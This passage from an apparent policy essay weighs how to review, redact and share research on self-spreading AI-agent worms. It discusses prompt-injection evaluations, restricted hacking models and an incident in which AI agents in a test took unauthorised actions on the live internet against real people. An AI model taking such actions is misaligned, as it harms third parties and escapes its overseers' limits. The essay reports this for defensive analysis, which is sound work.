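The Toronto team mainly proposes independent review of the containment plan, which addresses accidents. This review would happen before the experiment, when reviewers can still prevent harm. It also requires less agreement than a decision about publication, because experts can test whether a network is isolated but can only estimate how attackers will use a paper. Happe and Cito propose involving ordinary ethics boards whenever an attacking agent can reach its target over the public internet, which would cover some experiments that boards now miss.

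Hantke and colleagues recommend a steering body shared by the four main security conferences. It would write common policies and advise on difficult projects at the design stage, while each conference would still decide on individual papers. Their interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four, but doubted that anyone could run it across organisations with different managements and timetables. A steering body is easier to set up, but a paper rejected by one conference could still be accepted by another.

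For self-spreading attacks, a small shared board would probably work best. It would review the containment plan before the experiment and the publication plan before any preprint. Universities could refer cases to it instead of each finding its own experts. American universities that do high-risk biology must already form committees under the 2026 biosecurity policy, but few universities do enough worm research to justify a separate committee for it.

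### Objections to a review body

Delay is the most serious drawback, because defenders are exposed while they wait. USENIX took about 100 days from submission to decision in each of its 2026 rounds, longer than the 90 days Project Zero gives a vendor. A board would be far too slow if it started only after the decision, but it could do most of its work during the experiment. Authors could also publish a warning and defensive advice while the board considered the method. The board should have a deadline of a few weeks, after which authors could go ahead without its advice. Otherwise it would have little reason to hurry, like a vendor without a deadline.

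Leaks are harder to rule out. If, to take a hypothetical figure, each person who sees a secret has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent with five readers and 18 per cent with 20. A board that kept copies of several worms would also attract thieves. But reviewers rarely need to see the code to judge what a paper would reveal, and if they do, they can inspect it on the team's own isolated machines.

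There may not be enough reviewers. Submissions to the main conferences have more than doubled since 2020, and chairs told Hantke and colleagues that they already struggle to find reviewers. A board for all AI security research would soon be overwhelmed. One that considered only attacks that copy themselves would have had few cases so far, though AI will probably bring more. Outside experts could help, and USENIX Security has already paired philosophers with technical reviewers on its ethics committee. The board would also need people who run networks, because attack researchers alone would lack their experience. Osterholm made a similar complaint in the H5N1 dispute, when he said the NSABB had heard from nobody in frontline surveillance.

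A review board couldn't stop anyone from posting a preprint, but conferences could give authors a reason to wait. A team that posted a self-spreading attack without review would risk rejection unless it had a convincing explanation, such as an attack already under way. USENIX treats a failure to disclose a flaw the same way. The rule would influence academics who want to publish at a leading conference, who are also the most likely to write a detailed paper.

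A review board would have less influence on companies, which can publish on their own websites, as Anthropic did in October, and none on criminals such as TeamPCP. The law may not cover companies either. Happe and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, though releasing one as open source might end the exemption. They would like international rules that clearly protect legitimate research, but expect regulation to move slowly. Until then, a company might volunteer for review because outsiders distrust what it publishes about its competitors' models, and an independent board could confirm what its experiments tested.

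## What redaction leaves out and how well it holds

Redaction means publishing a result with chosen details left out. Authors or a review board can decide separately whether to publish each part of the work, as the Toronto team did when it published its measurements but withheld its code. Biologists have seldom tried this. The NSABB's plan to redact the H5N1 papers was never carried out, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors have almost always published similar papers in full.

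### A test for each component

A simple test is to publish a component if

d > r × (1 − c)

where d is the harm defenders would avert with it, r is the harm attackers could add with it, and c is the chance that attackers would soon have it anyway. (In the earlier formula for a whole publication, d was a share of the damage. Here it is an amount.) If attackers are certain to get the component soon, c is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so any benefit to defenders justifies publishing.

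To use invented numbers on an arbitrary scale, a summary of an experiment's results might have a d of 4, an r of 5 and a c of 0.5. Since d is greater than r times c, which is 2.5, the authors should publish the summary. Working code might have a d of 1, because few defenders need it, an r of 20 and the same c. Here r times c is 10, which is greater than d, so they should withhold the code.

Publishing is the better choice when c is above 1 − d/r. The table adds a description of the method, also with invented numbers.

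| Component | d | r | r × (1 − c) if c = 0.1 | If c = 0.5 | If c = 0.8 | Publish if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary results | 4 | 5 | 4.5, withhold | 2.5, publish | 1, publish | 0.2 |
| Description of the method | 3 | 8 | 7.2, withhold | 4, withhold | 1.6, publish | 0.625 |
| Working code | 1 | 20 | 18, withhold | 10, withhold | 4, withhold | 0.95 |

Authors often defend publication by saying that others are already building the same thing. On these numbers, that argument can justify publishing the description if they are fairly confident that this is true, but the code only if they are more than 95 per cent sure.

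A single value of c can also mislead, because attackers differ. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that people can safely share an easily discovered danger if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, sharing it may be risky, because most of them would never have found it. Suppose skilled attackers could do 15 units of harm with a component and have a 90 per cent chance of getting it without publication, while unskilled attackers could do 5 units and have a 20 per cent chance. Publishing then adds 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 units of expected harm. An author who assumed a 90 per cent chance for everyone would calculate only 2 units, and would wrongly publish a component worth 3 units to defenders.

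How much a component helps an attacker also depends on which others the attacker already has. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which one piece matters less while many others are missing and the hardest piece to find matters most. Once a team has published its method, its test network or list of tools may be more useful to an attacker, so the team should estimate r again for whatever it is still withholding.

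### Who is tempted to misjudge the numbers

All three quantities are hard to estimate. Attackers don't announce what they already know, which hides c. Defenders who avert an attack may never learn that they did, which hides d. And r depends on rare, very large events that may have no precedent. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* notes that the 2012 US policy on dual-use biology required an assessment of risks and benefits but gave no indication of how to quantify them. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that publishers, funders and security agencies help develop criteria for redacting particular details when the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefits of immediate disclosure. That is much the same comparison as the test above, and anyone using the criteria would still have to estimate the harm and the benefits.

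Authors have reasons to overestimate d and c, because publishing helps their careers. Lewis and colleagues point out that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers choose not to publish. But keeping material private gives a researcher a head start on competitors, which may lead them to overestimate r. Officials are likely to overestimate r too, since people will blame them for an attack that follows a paper they approved, but rarely for a defence that nobody built. A team can at least ask someone with no stake in the paper to estimate c, then check whether the decision changes across the range of plausible estimates.

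### The botulinum toxin of 2013

Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins against it. Scientists knew of seven types when Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found what seemed to be an eighth in a sample from a sick baby. The team called it type H and reported that the available antitoxins didn't neutralise it.

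In October 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, which the journal normally requires authors to put in a public database. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the researchers wanted to keep anyone from making the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed, and the plan was to release the sequence afterwards. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) praised the decision in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*. They knew of no earlier life sciences paper that a journal had redacted for security reasons. They also asked who would get the sequence, how anyone would confirm the work, and whether the sequence would ever be released.

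An investigation six months later showed that nobody had settled these questions. According to NPR's *Who's protecting whom from deadly toxin* (2014), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked Arnon for the bacteria in 2011 but did not receive them until January 2014. Federal officials wanted to use them to test the stockpiled antitoxins and the vaccines then in development. The California department had told reporters that it withheld the sequence at the request of federal agencies, but later admitted that this was untrue. Withholding it had been Arnon's idea. The journal's editors had expected him to share the material with reputable scientists, but researchers in Germany and Wisconsin who asked for it were turned away.

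The stockpiled antitoxin worked when the CDC finally tested it. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types, as one of the researchers who had been refused access suspected. Susan Maslanka of the CDC guessed that the California team had used a less potent antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Study novel botulinum toxin less dangerous thought*. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014. Paul Keim, who had chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, noted that researchers had needed to work out the sequence again from scratch.

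Arnon's team mistakenly put r very high because no antitoxin seemed to work, and withholding the material kept other laboratories from discovering the error. The sequence was also to stay secret until someone had an antitoxin, but the secrecy limited who could work on one. A fixed date for reconsidering the decision would have avoided this second problem.

There is no evidence that the delay hurt a patient, but it left the government unsure for more than two years whether its defences had a gap. Andreas Rummel, the German researcher, told NPR that without at least part of the sequence, laboratories couldn't identify patients poisoned by the toxin. If type H had really resisted treatment, the delay would also have held up work on an antitoxin that people needed.

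In NPR's *Worries about unusual botulinum toxin prove unfounded* (2014), the California department defended itself by saying that it rarely discovers anything of this kind and that the lack of an immediate threat allowed it to proceed carefully. Keim still thought the journal's solution was effective, because it spread the warning and left out what an attacker would need. But he said other laboratories should have received the bacteria sooner, and the sequence could have been shared with them in confidence. That seems right, since the CDC mainly needed the bacteria, which a journal article could not have supplied. Leaving the sequence out of the papers did less damage than refusing to share privately with people who could have tested the claim.

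One of the journal's reviewers had advised waiting a year or two and then publishing everything. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but thought the papers had little value for medicine or biodefence without it. Waiting would have protected the sequence equally well, but it would also have delayed the warning.

### When others know it can be done

David Relman, a member of the NSABB, wrote in 2013 that withholding the toxin's sequence could bring only temporary benefits, because the data would inevitably spread. A case from 2026 gives some indication of how long such benefits last.

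In March, Google's quantum computing researchers announced that a future quantum computer could break the encryption behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than people had thought. No existing machine can do this, but replacing the encryption takes years. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that Google consulted the US government and kept its design for the attack private. Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why, so anyone could check that it had a working design of the size it claimed.

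About two months later André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published a design with similar costs. Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement that Google withheld, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney admits that the team's earlier papers contained the key ideas and that anyone could combine them. Even without those papers, Gidney thinks the secret wouldn't have lasted, because announcing a solution and refusing to share it draws people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Google's paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), concedes that the wording of the proven statement also revealed two facts about the general approach. Gidney now favours publishing openly.

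That conclusion fits quantum attacks better than worms. Hiding a design for two months protects nobody from a quantum computer that doesn't exist yet, but two months could matter a lot to people who run AI agents, since they can change a setting within a day of hearing the warning. Schrottenloher was also an academic working in the open, so his speed may be a poor guide to how quickly a criminal would have reached the same result. But any team planning to redact a paper should first reread its own earlier ones, and should expect the published claim to raise c. Redaction can't prevent that, because the claim is the part defenders most need.

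### Fixes, drafts and talks

A software fix can reveal what a paper leaves out. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes tests in which AI used patches for Firefox and Windows to build working exploits in hours. If a demonstrated attack relies on a patched flaw, leaving the flaw's name out of the paper won't hide it from a skilled attacker for long.

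Redaction may still be worth doing. Attackers ignore most public flaws, but a paper that showed which ones were useful for spreading would draw attention to them. Patches also reveal only flaws, so no vendor's update will contain the details the Toronto team withheld about how its worm reasons.

Information can also get out through the researchers, as it did when Fouchier described his H5N1 result at a conference. Arnon worried about leaks, so he had his team delete emails that might contain sensitive information and keep the sequence off hard drives. He also warned the journal that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law, and NPR later used that law to obtain his emails. Researchers at public universities may face similar requests.

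Trying to hide a result late can be worse than never hiding it. Lewis and colleagues argue that a public dispute over whether to release a result draws attention to it, and that attackers can learn from the dispute which approaches experts fear most. A team should therefore decide what to leave out before the first talk or preprint.

### AI and missing details

AI models may be able to fill the gaps in a redacted paper. The best public evidence involves a design that Google withheld. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved a design for the same task, each building on the others' published attempts. By 26 July they had cut its cost score by 86 per cent, to less than half the score of Google's design. The comparison is rough because the two designs followed somewhat different rules, but the contestants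 had clearly caught up with a well-funded laboratory in under four months.

Long and colleagues found that the agents complemented human judgment, so the contest doesn't show that AI alone would have succeeded. The contestants also had an automatic scorer, which showed them at once whether an attempt was better. AI is most useful for filling a gap when a computer can check each guess, as it often can for software attacks.

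Better AI can push the decision about publishing a description either way, so it doesn't necessarily make redaction pointless. If AI raised c from 0.5 to 0.8, the result in the table for the description would change from withhold to publish. But AI can also turn a description into code, so publishing the description could become almost as dangerous as publishing the code. If the description's r also rose from 8 to 20, the comparison at a c of 0.8 would be 3 against 4, and the team should still withhold it. The team should withhold working code in both cases, because the harm it could add is so much larger than its benefit to defenders.

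### Checking a result with parts missing

The main scientific objection to redaction is that other scientists can't check the work. Casadevall and colleagues list the usual arguments that a redacted study can't be reproduced and that the missing data may be essential to its conclusions. Eric Johnson, a botulism researcher in Wisconsin, made the same complaint about botulinum toxin type H in a letter to the journal, and the toxin turned out not to be what the papers had claimed.

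Experiments on AI agents can go wrong in ways that a reader of the results would never notice. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a test of attacks in which malicious instructions hidden in an email or file take control of an agent. The software running the test had failed to deliver 39 of the 43 malicious texts but counted each one as an attack anyway. It also recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was only doing its user's job. When Shaw rescored the same runs correctly, the success rate fell from 21.7 per cent to 1.2 per cent. One model with a reported rate of 62.8 per cent scored zero in a corrected test. (With only 43 attacks, its true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.)

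Shaw audited one test of single agents, so the results don't show that papers on self-spreading attacks contain similar errors. But readers couldn't have found the errors from the published percentages, only by comparing the program with its data. If both had been redacted for safety, readers would have gone on believing that some models were far easier to attack than they were, and defenders might have spent money on the wrong problem.

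A journal or conference can ask a few reviewers to examine the withheld parts in confidence. This is the easiest option, and it would probably catch an error like the undelivered texts if the reviewers looked at the records of the runs as well as the paper. But a few reviewers can easily miss things. Google published the program that checked its zero-knowledge proof, and an outsider, Keegan Ryan, found bugs that could have made the program accept an invalid design. Google has fixed them, but Ryan could find them only because the program was public.

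Repeating the experiment in another laboratory gives stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion. The CDC repeated the type H experiment once it had the bacteria. For a worm, a second team would have to receive the code or build its own, and either would create another place from which the worm could escape. A replication that others publish in full also ends the secrecy. Schrottenloher's paper was good evidence that Google's claim was true, but it also made a comparable design public.

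Releasing the test environment lets many more people check at least part of the work. They can see whether the simulated machines or agents were realistic, whether the ordinary protections were on, and whether the scoring rules counted the right things. The release also gives an attacker's AI an automatic scorer like the one in the quantum contest, so r is not zero, though probably small for a network like the Toronto team's.

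The test environment can't show what happened in the original runs. Shaw's software therefore records every action an agent takes, so that others can recalculate most results without rerunning the attack. Records of an agent-to-agent attack would include the text that carries it, which researchers would have to replace with a harmless placeholder. Readers could then check that something reached each agent and see what the agent did next, but they would have to rely on a confidential reviewer to confirm that the removed text was the cause.

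## Staged release and access for vetted researchers

Some readers, such as laboratories checking the result or companies testing their defences, still need the material that a redacted paper leaves out. Staged release can give it to them. Authors can stage a release by time, publishing some parts now and others later, or by audience, giving some parts only to people who have passed a check of their identity and purpose. Coordinated disclosure combines the two, because the vendor sees everything first and the public waits for a patch or a deadline.

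Delaying full release makes sense when the danger will shrink, for instance because a vendor is writing a patch. Everyone gets the material in the end, so the delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens during it. If the danger will last, limiting access to vetted researchers is more suitable. The limit can stay in place for as long as the holder keeps the material secure, but somebody has to run the scheme and decide who gets access.

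### GPT-2 and release over time

The best-known staged release of an AI model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version in November. It also shared larger versions with a few research groups before publishing them.

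Other people could build GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full-sized model. In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released their own version of it and estimated that the computing had cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the original less than three months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The lack of an obvious wave of abuse after GPT-2's staged release could mean that the staging worked, or that the model was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, because no obvious wave of abuse followed the students' release either. The delay still gave researchers some months to study how to detect machine-written text.

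OpenAI could watch how people used the smaller versions of GPT-2 before it released the larger ones. Researchers who build a worm can't do this, because the first misuse they see might be the outbreak they wanted to prevent. They would do better to release each stage once defenders have taken a specific step, such as switching on a particular control, than on a set date or after a period without attacks.

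### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

The most developed example of staging release by audience comes from biology. Companies that make DNA for customers screen orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) showed that open-source AI software could redesign proteins of concern so that the screening tools often missed them. They also developed patches that greatly improved detection.

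The team first staged its release over time. Two of its members found the weakness in 2023, and the main screening systems had a patch within a week or two. The team extended the tests to more proteins, and in about July 2024 it alerted DNA companies around the world to the weakness and told them where to get the updated software. It posted a preprint in December 2024 and published in *Science* in October 2025. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, the lead author, recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the first paper took about a month to write. The team then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish.

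Some experts wanted the team to publish everything so that other researchers could build on it, while others warned that the details would help an attacker. The team compromised by withholding the sensitive parts, but the peer reviewers at *Science* asked to see some of them. The team then proposed that a third party hold the material and decide who could have it, and the journal agreed. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, this was, as far as the team knew, the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for dangerous information. No such system existed in 2012, when one was needed for the H5N1 papers.

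The authors asked what harm someone might do with each item, and whether publishing it would add to what an attacker could already get. This let them restore much of what the preprint had left out. They sorted the rest into three tiers by how much work each would save an attacker: the redesigned sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening had caught, and the software.

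### The parts of an access scheme

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the material. As an outside holder, it has no head start to protect, unlike the Californian team that turned away other researchers who wanted to study its botulinum toxin. However, IBBIS's technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-wrote the paper. Her knowledge of the work should help IBBIS judge applications, but her authorship also gives the organisation some stake in how others judge the paper.

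Applicants give their identity, affiliation and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Alexanian said most people with a recognisable institution and a reason for wanting the data should get it, and that someone without an institution can explain why they don't have one. She described the aim as information that is "open but not completely public".

Another approach is to vet institutions and let them vouch for their own people. *Know your scientist* proposes that hosts of biological AI tools consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee, a good compliance record or an existing relationship with the host, and that they be stricter with riskier tools. An institution could sponsor visiting scholars and independent researchers. Relying on institutions would save the host a lot of work, but one careless institution could vouch for people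 the host would have turned down.

Identity is the easiest thing to check, but it doesn't establish what somebody will do. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that AI companies should verify users because the wording of a borderline request can't show whether it is legitimate, and anyone can invent a reassuring explanation. *BioTIER* (2026) also recommends verified access for some biological questions, but warns that users may share their credentials or fake an identity, that institutions differ in how well they supervise people, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. These positions are compatible, because checking a person is better than judging a request by its wording but will still give access to some people who would misuse it.

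Honest applicants will usually far outnumber dishonest ones, so even careful checks will mostly turn away honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten of them mean harm. If the checks stop nine of the ten but also turn away 5 per cent of honest applicants, the holder will refuse nine dishonest people and about 50 honest ones, and one dishonest applicant will still get the material. About 85 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes, which is a strong argument for allowing appeals.

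IBBIS tells applicants why it rejected them and invites them to reply if they think the reasons are wrong. This is better than giving no explanation, but the reply goes to the organisation that made the decision. A scheme for more dangerous material could send appeals to someone who took no part in the first review.

Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the tier that includes a promise of confidentiality. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether AI models give out dangerous biomedical information, sets more detailed terms for its restricted material. Under those terms, applicants should include a plan for handling the data and agree not to pass the material on, use it to make a system more capable, or reproduce sensitive parts in public. They may get only the smallest portion their research needs. Such agreements give honest recipients clear rules and let the holder of the material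 penalize careless ones, but they can't retrieve a file that has leaked.

Running an access scheme costs money long after a research grant ends, and universities may not count this work towards promotion. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment meant to pay for storage and administration in perpetuity, which few academic teams could do. The team modelled it on the endowment for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which is meant to last as long as the university.

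The arrangement also provides for lifting restrictions when the risk subsides, and for passing the material to another trusted organisation if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft Research's description doesn't specify how anyone will decide that the risk has subsided. A regular review would help, because the material becomes outdated. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, also a co-author, pointed out in the podcast that the AI tools in the study were already two years old when the study appeared. He would like someone to repeat the work every six months.

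Both of Microsoft's accounts came out within days of the paper, too early to include figures on applications, refusals or waiting times. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether the scheme works. Delays matter because defenders can't use the material until they receive it, and access under another scheme has been slow. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for internal data from large online platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported on 20 May that researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had yet obtained access. The EU scheme involves regulators, as well as companies that may not want to share their data, so IBBIS could well be faster.

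### Restricted AI models

AI companies now restrict access to models that are good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited public access to it after claiming that the model could find thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. According to Happe and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Restricting such a model is meant to let defenders fix flaws in their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

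The head start was short, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and Happe and colleagues describe its capabilities as comparable. Anthropic still kept a restricted tier. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The restriction now applies mainly to using the model without those safeguards.

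An AI company can release a model in stages because its customers use the model without possessing a copy, so the company can still add a safeguard or close an account. A worm is a finished piece of harmful code, and anyone who receives a copy can run it on their own machines, where the sender can't observe its use or take it back. A model also has many harmless uses that justify wide access, whereas only a few specialists have a reason to run a worm.

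Restricting a tool is also less useful if others can rebuild it, as the Brown students did with GPT-2. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces an experiment on whether AI can now rebuild such tools. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), coding agents received a limited description of a published biological AI tool, the resources to train it, and a fixed amount of time and computing. The agents came close to the original's performance on one tool and matched or exceeded the published results on another. No attempt clearly succeeded on a third.

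The full paper helped the agents slightly more than the abstract alone on the first tool, but made no consistent difference on the others. For these tools at least, cutting the paper down further would have protected little. The result may not apply directly to worms, because the experiment supplied training resources that an outsider might not have, and the agents may have remembered some of the tools from their own training. Still, before a team withholds its code and sets up an elaborate access scheme, it should test whether an AI agent can rebuild the code from the published paper. It should run the test in an isolated environment, since a success would produce another copy of the worm.

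### Why a worm is harder to share

Unlike IBBIS's material, a worm can do harm as soon as someone runs it on a connected machine. The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies and how long people keep them. If each organisation with a copy has, say, a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in any year, and 200 organisations keep copies for three years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995^600, or about 95 per cent. With five organisations, it is about 7 per cent.

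Yet there are far more than 200 defenders. Every organisation that runs AI agents may need protection, and nobody could vet them all. Most don't need the code, only to know which settings to change, and a public paper can include that. The people with the best case for access are the makers of security products and agent software, whose work protects many others, and the researchers who compare defences.

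Researchers may also need access quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers a proposal to put biological data into restricted tiers, and raises the possibility that the restrictions would have covered much of the early research on how the virus's mutations affected its ability to infect cells. Similarly, if a worm resembling a laboratory prototype began to spread, response teams would want the prototype within hours, and a committee that meets once a month would be too slow. The prototype's holder could approve some teams in advance and give it to them only in an emergency.

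### Who gets left out

Access rules tend to favour people who are already established. A scheme that requires a recognised institution, an oversight committee and a secure laboratory will admit a large American university more easily than a small security company in Nairobi, though both may be defending against the same attack. *Know your scientist* suggests federal research funding as one sign of trust, but that funding is available mainly to Americans. Governments may also prefer allies, and export controls can turn that preference into law.

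Carter and Butchello (2026) propose in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that access should depend on how risky the tool is. *AIxBio*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's introduction to their framework, adds that security should be balanced with equitable access. Tiered access helps with this because the holder can reserve demanding checks for the most dangerous material and let many more people use the rest.

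In the top tier, wider access conflicts directly with security, because every extra holder of a worm could leak it. A few measures would help without adding much risk. The worm's current holder could let national computer emergency response teams sponsor applicants from their own countries, pay for applicants to use a secure laboratory elsewhere, and publish the number of applications and refusals by country, which would at least show whether the rules were shutting out whole regions. Wider access matters for security as well as fairness, because a worm that spreads through poorly defended networks in one country can go on to attack every other.

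### Who should hold the code

The researchers' own university is the natural first holder of a worm, and the Toronto team was planning its access process with its university. But a university may be a poor place to keep a worm for ten years, because students graduate, professors change jobs, visitors come and go, and many people share the network. A university also has a reason to favour its own researchers and partners.

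Biology has a precedent for restricting access to dangerous research material. In 1978 a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox, and the virus almost certainly came from a laboratory in the same building. Countries then destroyed their stocks or handed them over, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the live virus. A World Health Organization committee reviews proposals for research on it. Keeping the virus in two laboratories reduces the chance of an accident, but it also gives two governments control over material that concerns everyone.

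Even government bodies that specialise in testing dangerous AI models make mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, which nobody should give a worm. It noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and published an account a week later.

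No type of institution is clearly safe, so the choice of who holds the code should probably depend on whether a particular institution can show that it has an isolated network, a system for recording who accesses the code, funding for many years and a plan for closing down. An institution other than the authors' university would also find it easier to refuse requests from the authors' friends.

### Testing defences without handing over the worm

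A holder could avoid most leaks by keeping the code and running the tests itself. A company would send in its security product or a copy of its agent's configuration, and the holder would run the worm against it on an isolated network and send back the results. The company would use the worm without possessing it, much as a customer uses Mythos, so hundreds of defenders could benefit from a single copy.

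Antivirus testing already works partly this way. Laboratories such as AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria keep collections of malware, run security products against them and publish the scores. They mostly use malware that is already in circulation, so a leak from their collections would add less danger than the escape of a new worm. The Toronto team's published plans included an open test network and a way to request the worm, but no testing service of this kind.

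Biology has a version that also protects the defender's secrets. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes Secure DNA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019 and screens DNA orders against a database of hazards. The order and the database stay encrypted during the comparison, so the holder of the database doesn't see the customer's design and nobody can search the database for dangerous sequences. The software was still free to use in April 2026. Running a whole worm under encryption is much harder than comparing two encrypted lists, so a testing service would probably have to see each company's configuration and promise to keep it confidential.

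An attacker could also apply to such a service, submit a copy of a target's system as if it were their own, and learn whether the worm would get in. The holder could reduce this danger by checking applicants, limiting how many tests each may run, and reporting only whether a defence held and, if it failed, at what general stage. But vague results make it harder for honest companies to fix their products, so the holder might give more detail to those it knows well. Companies might also learn to stop only the one worm in the collection. The holder could reduce that problem by keeping several variants, but it would then have to build and protect more worms.
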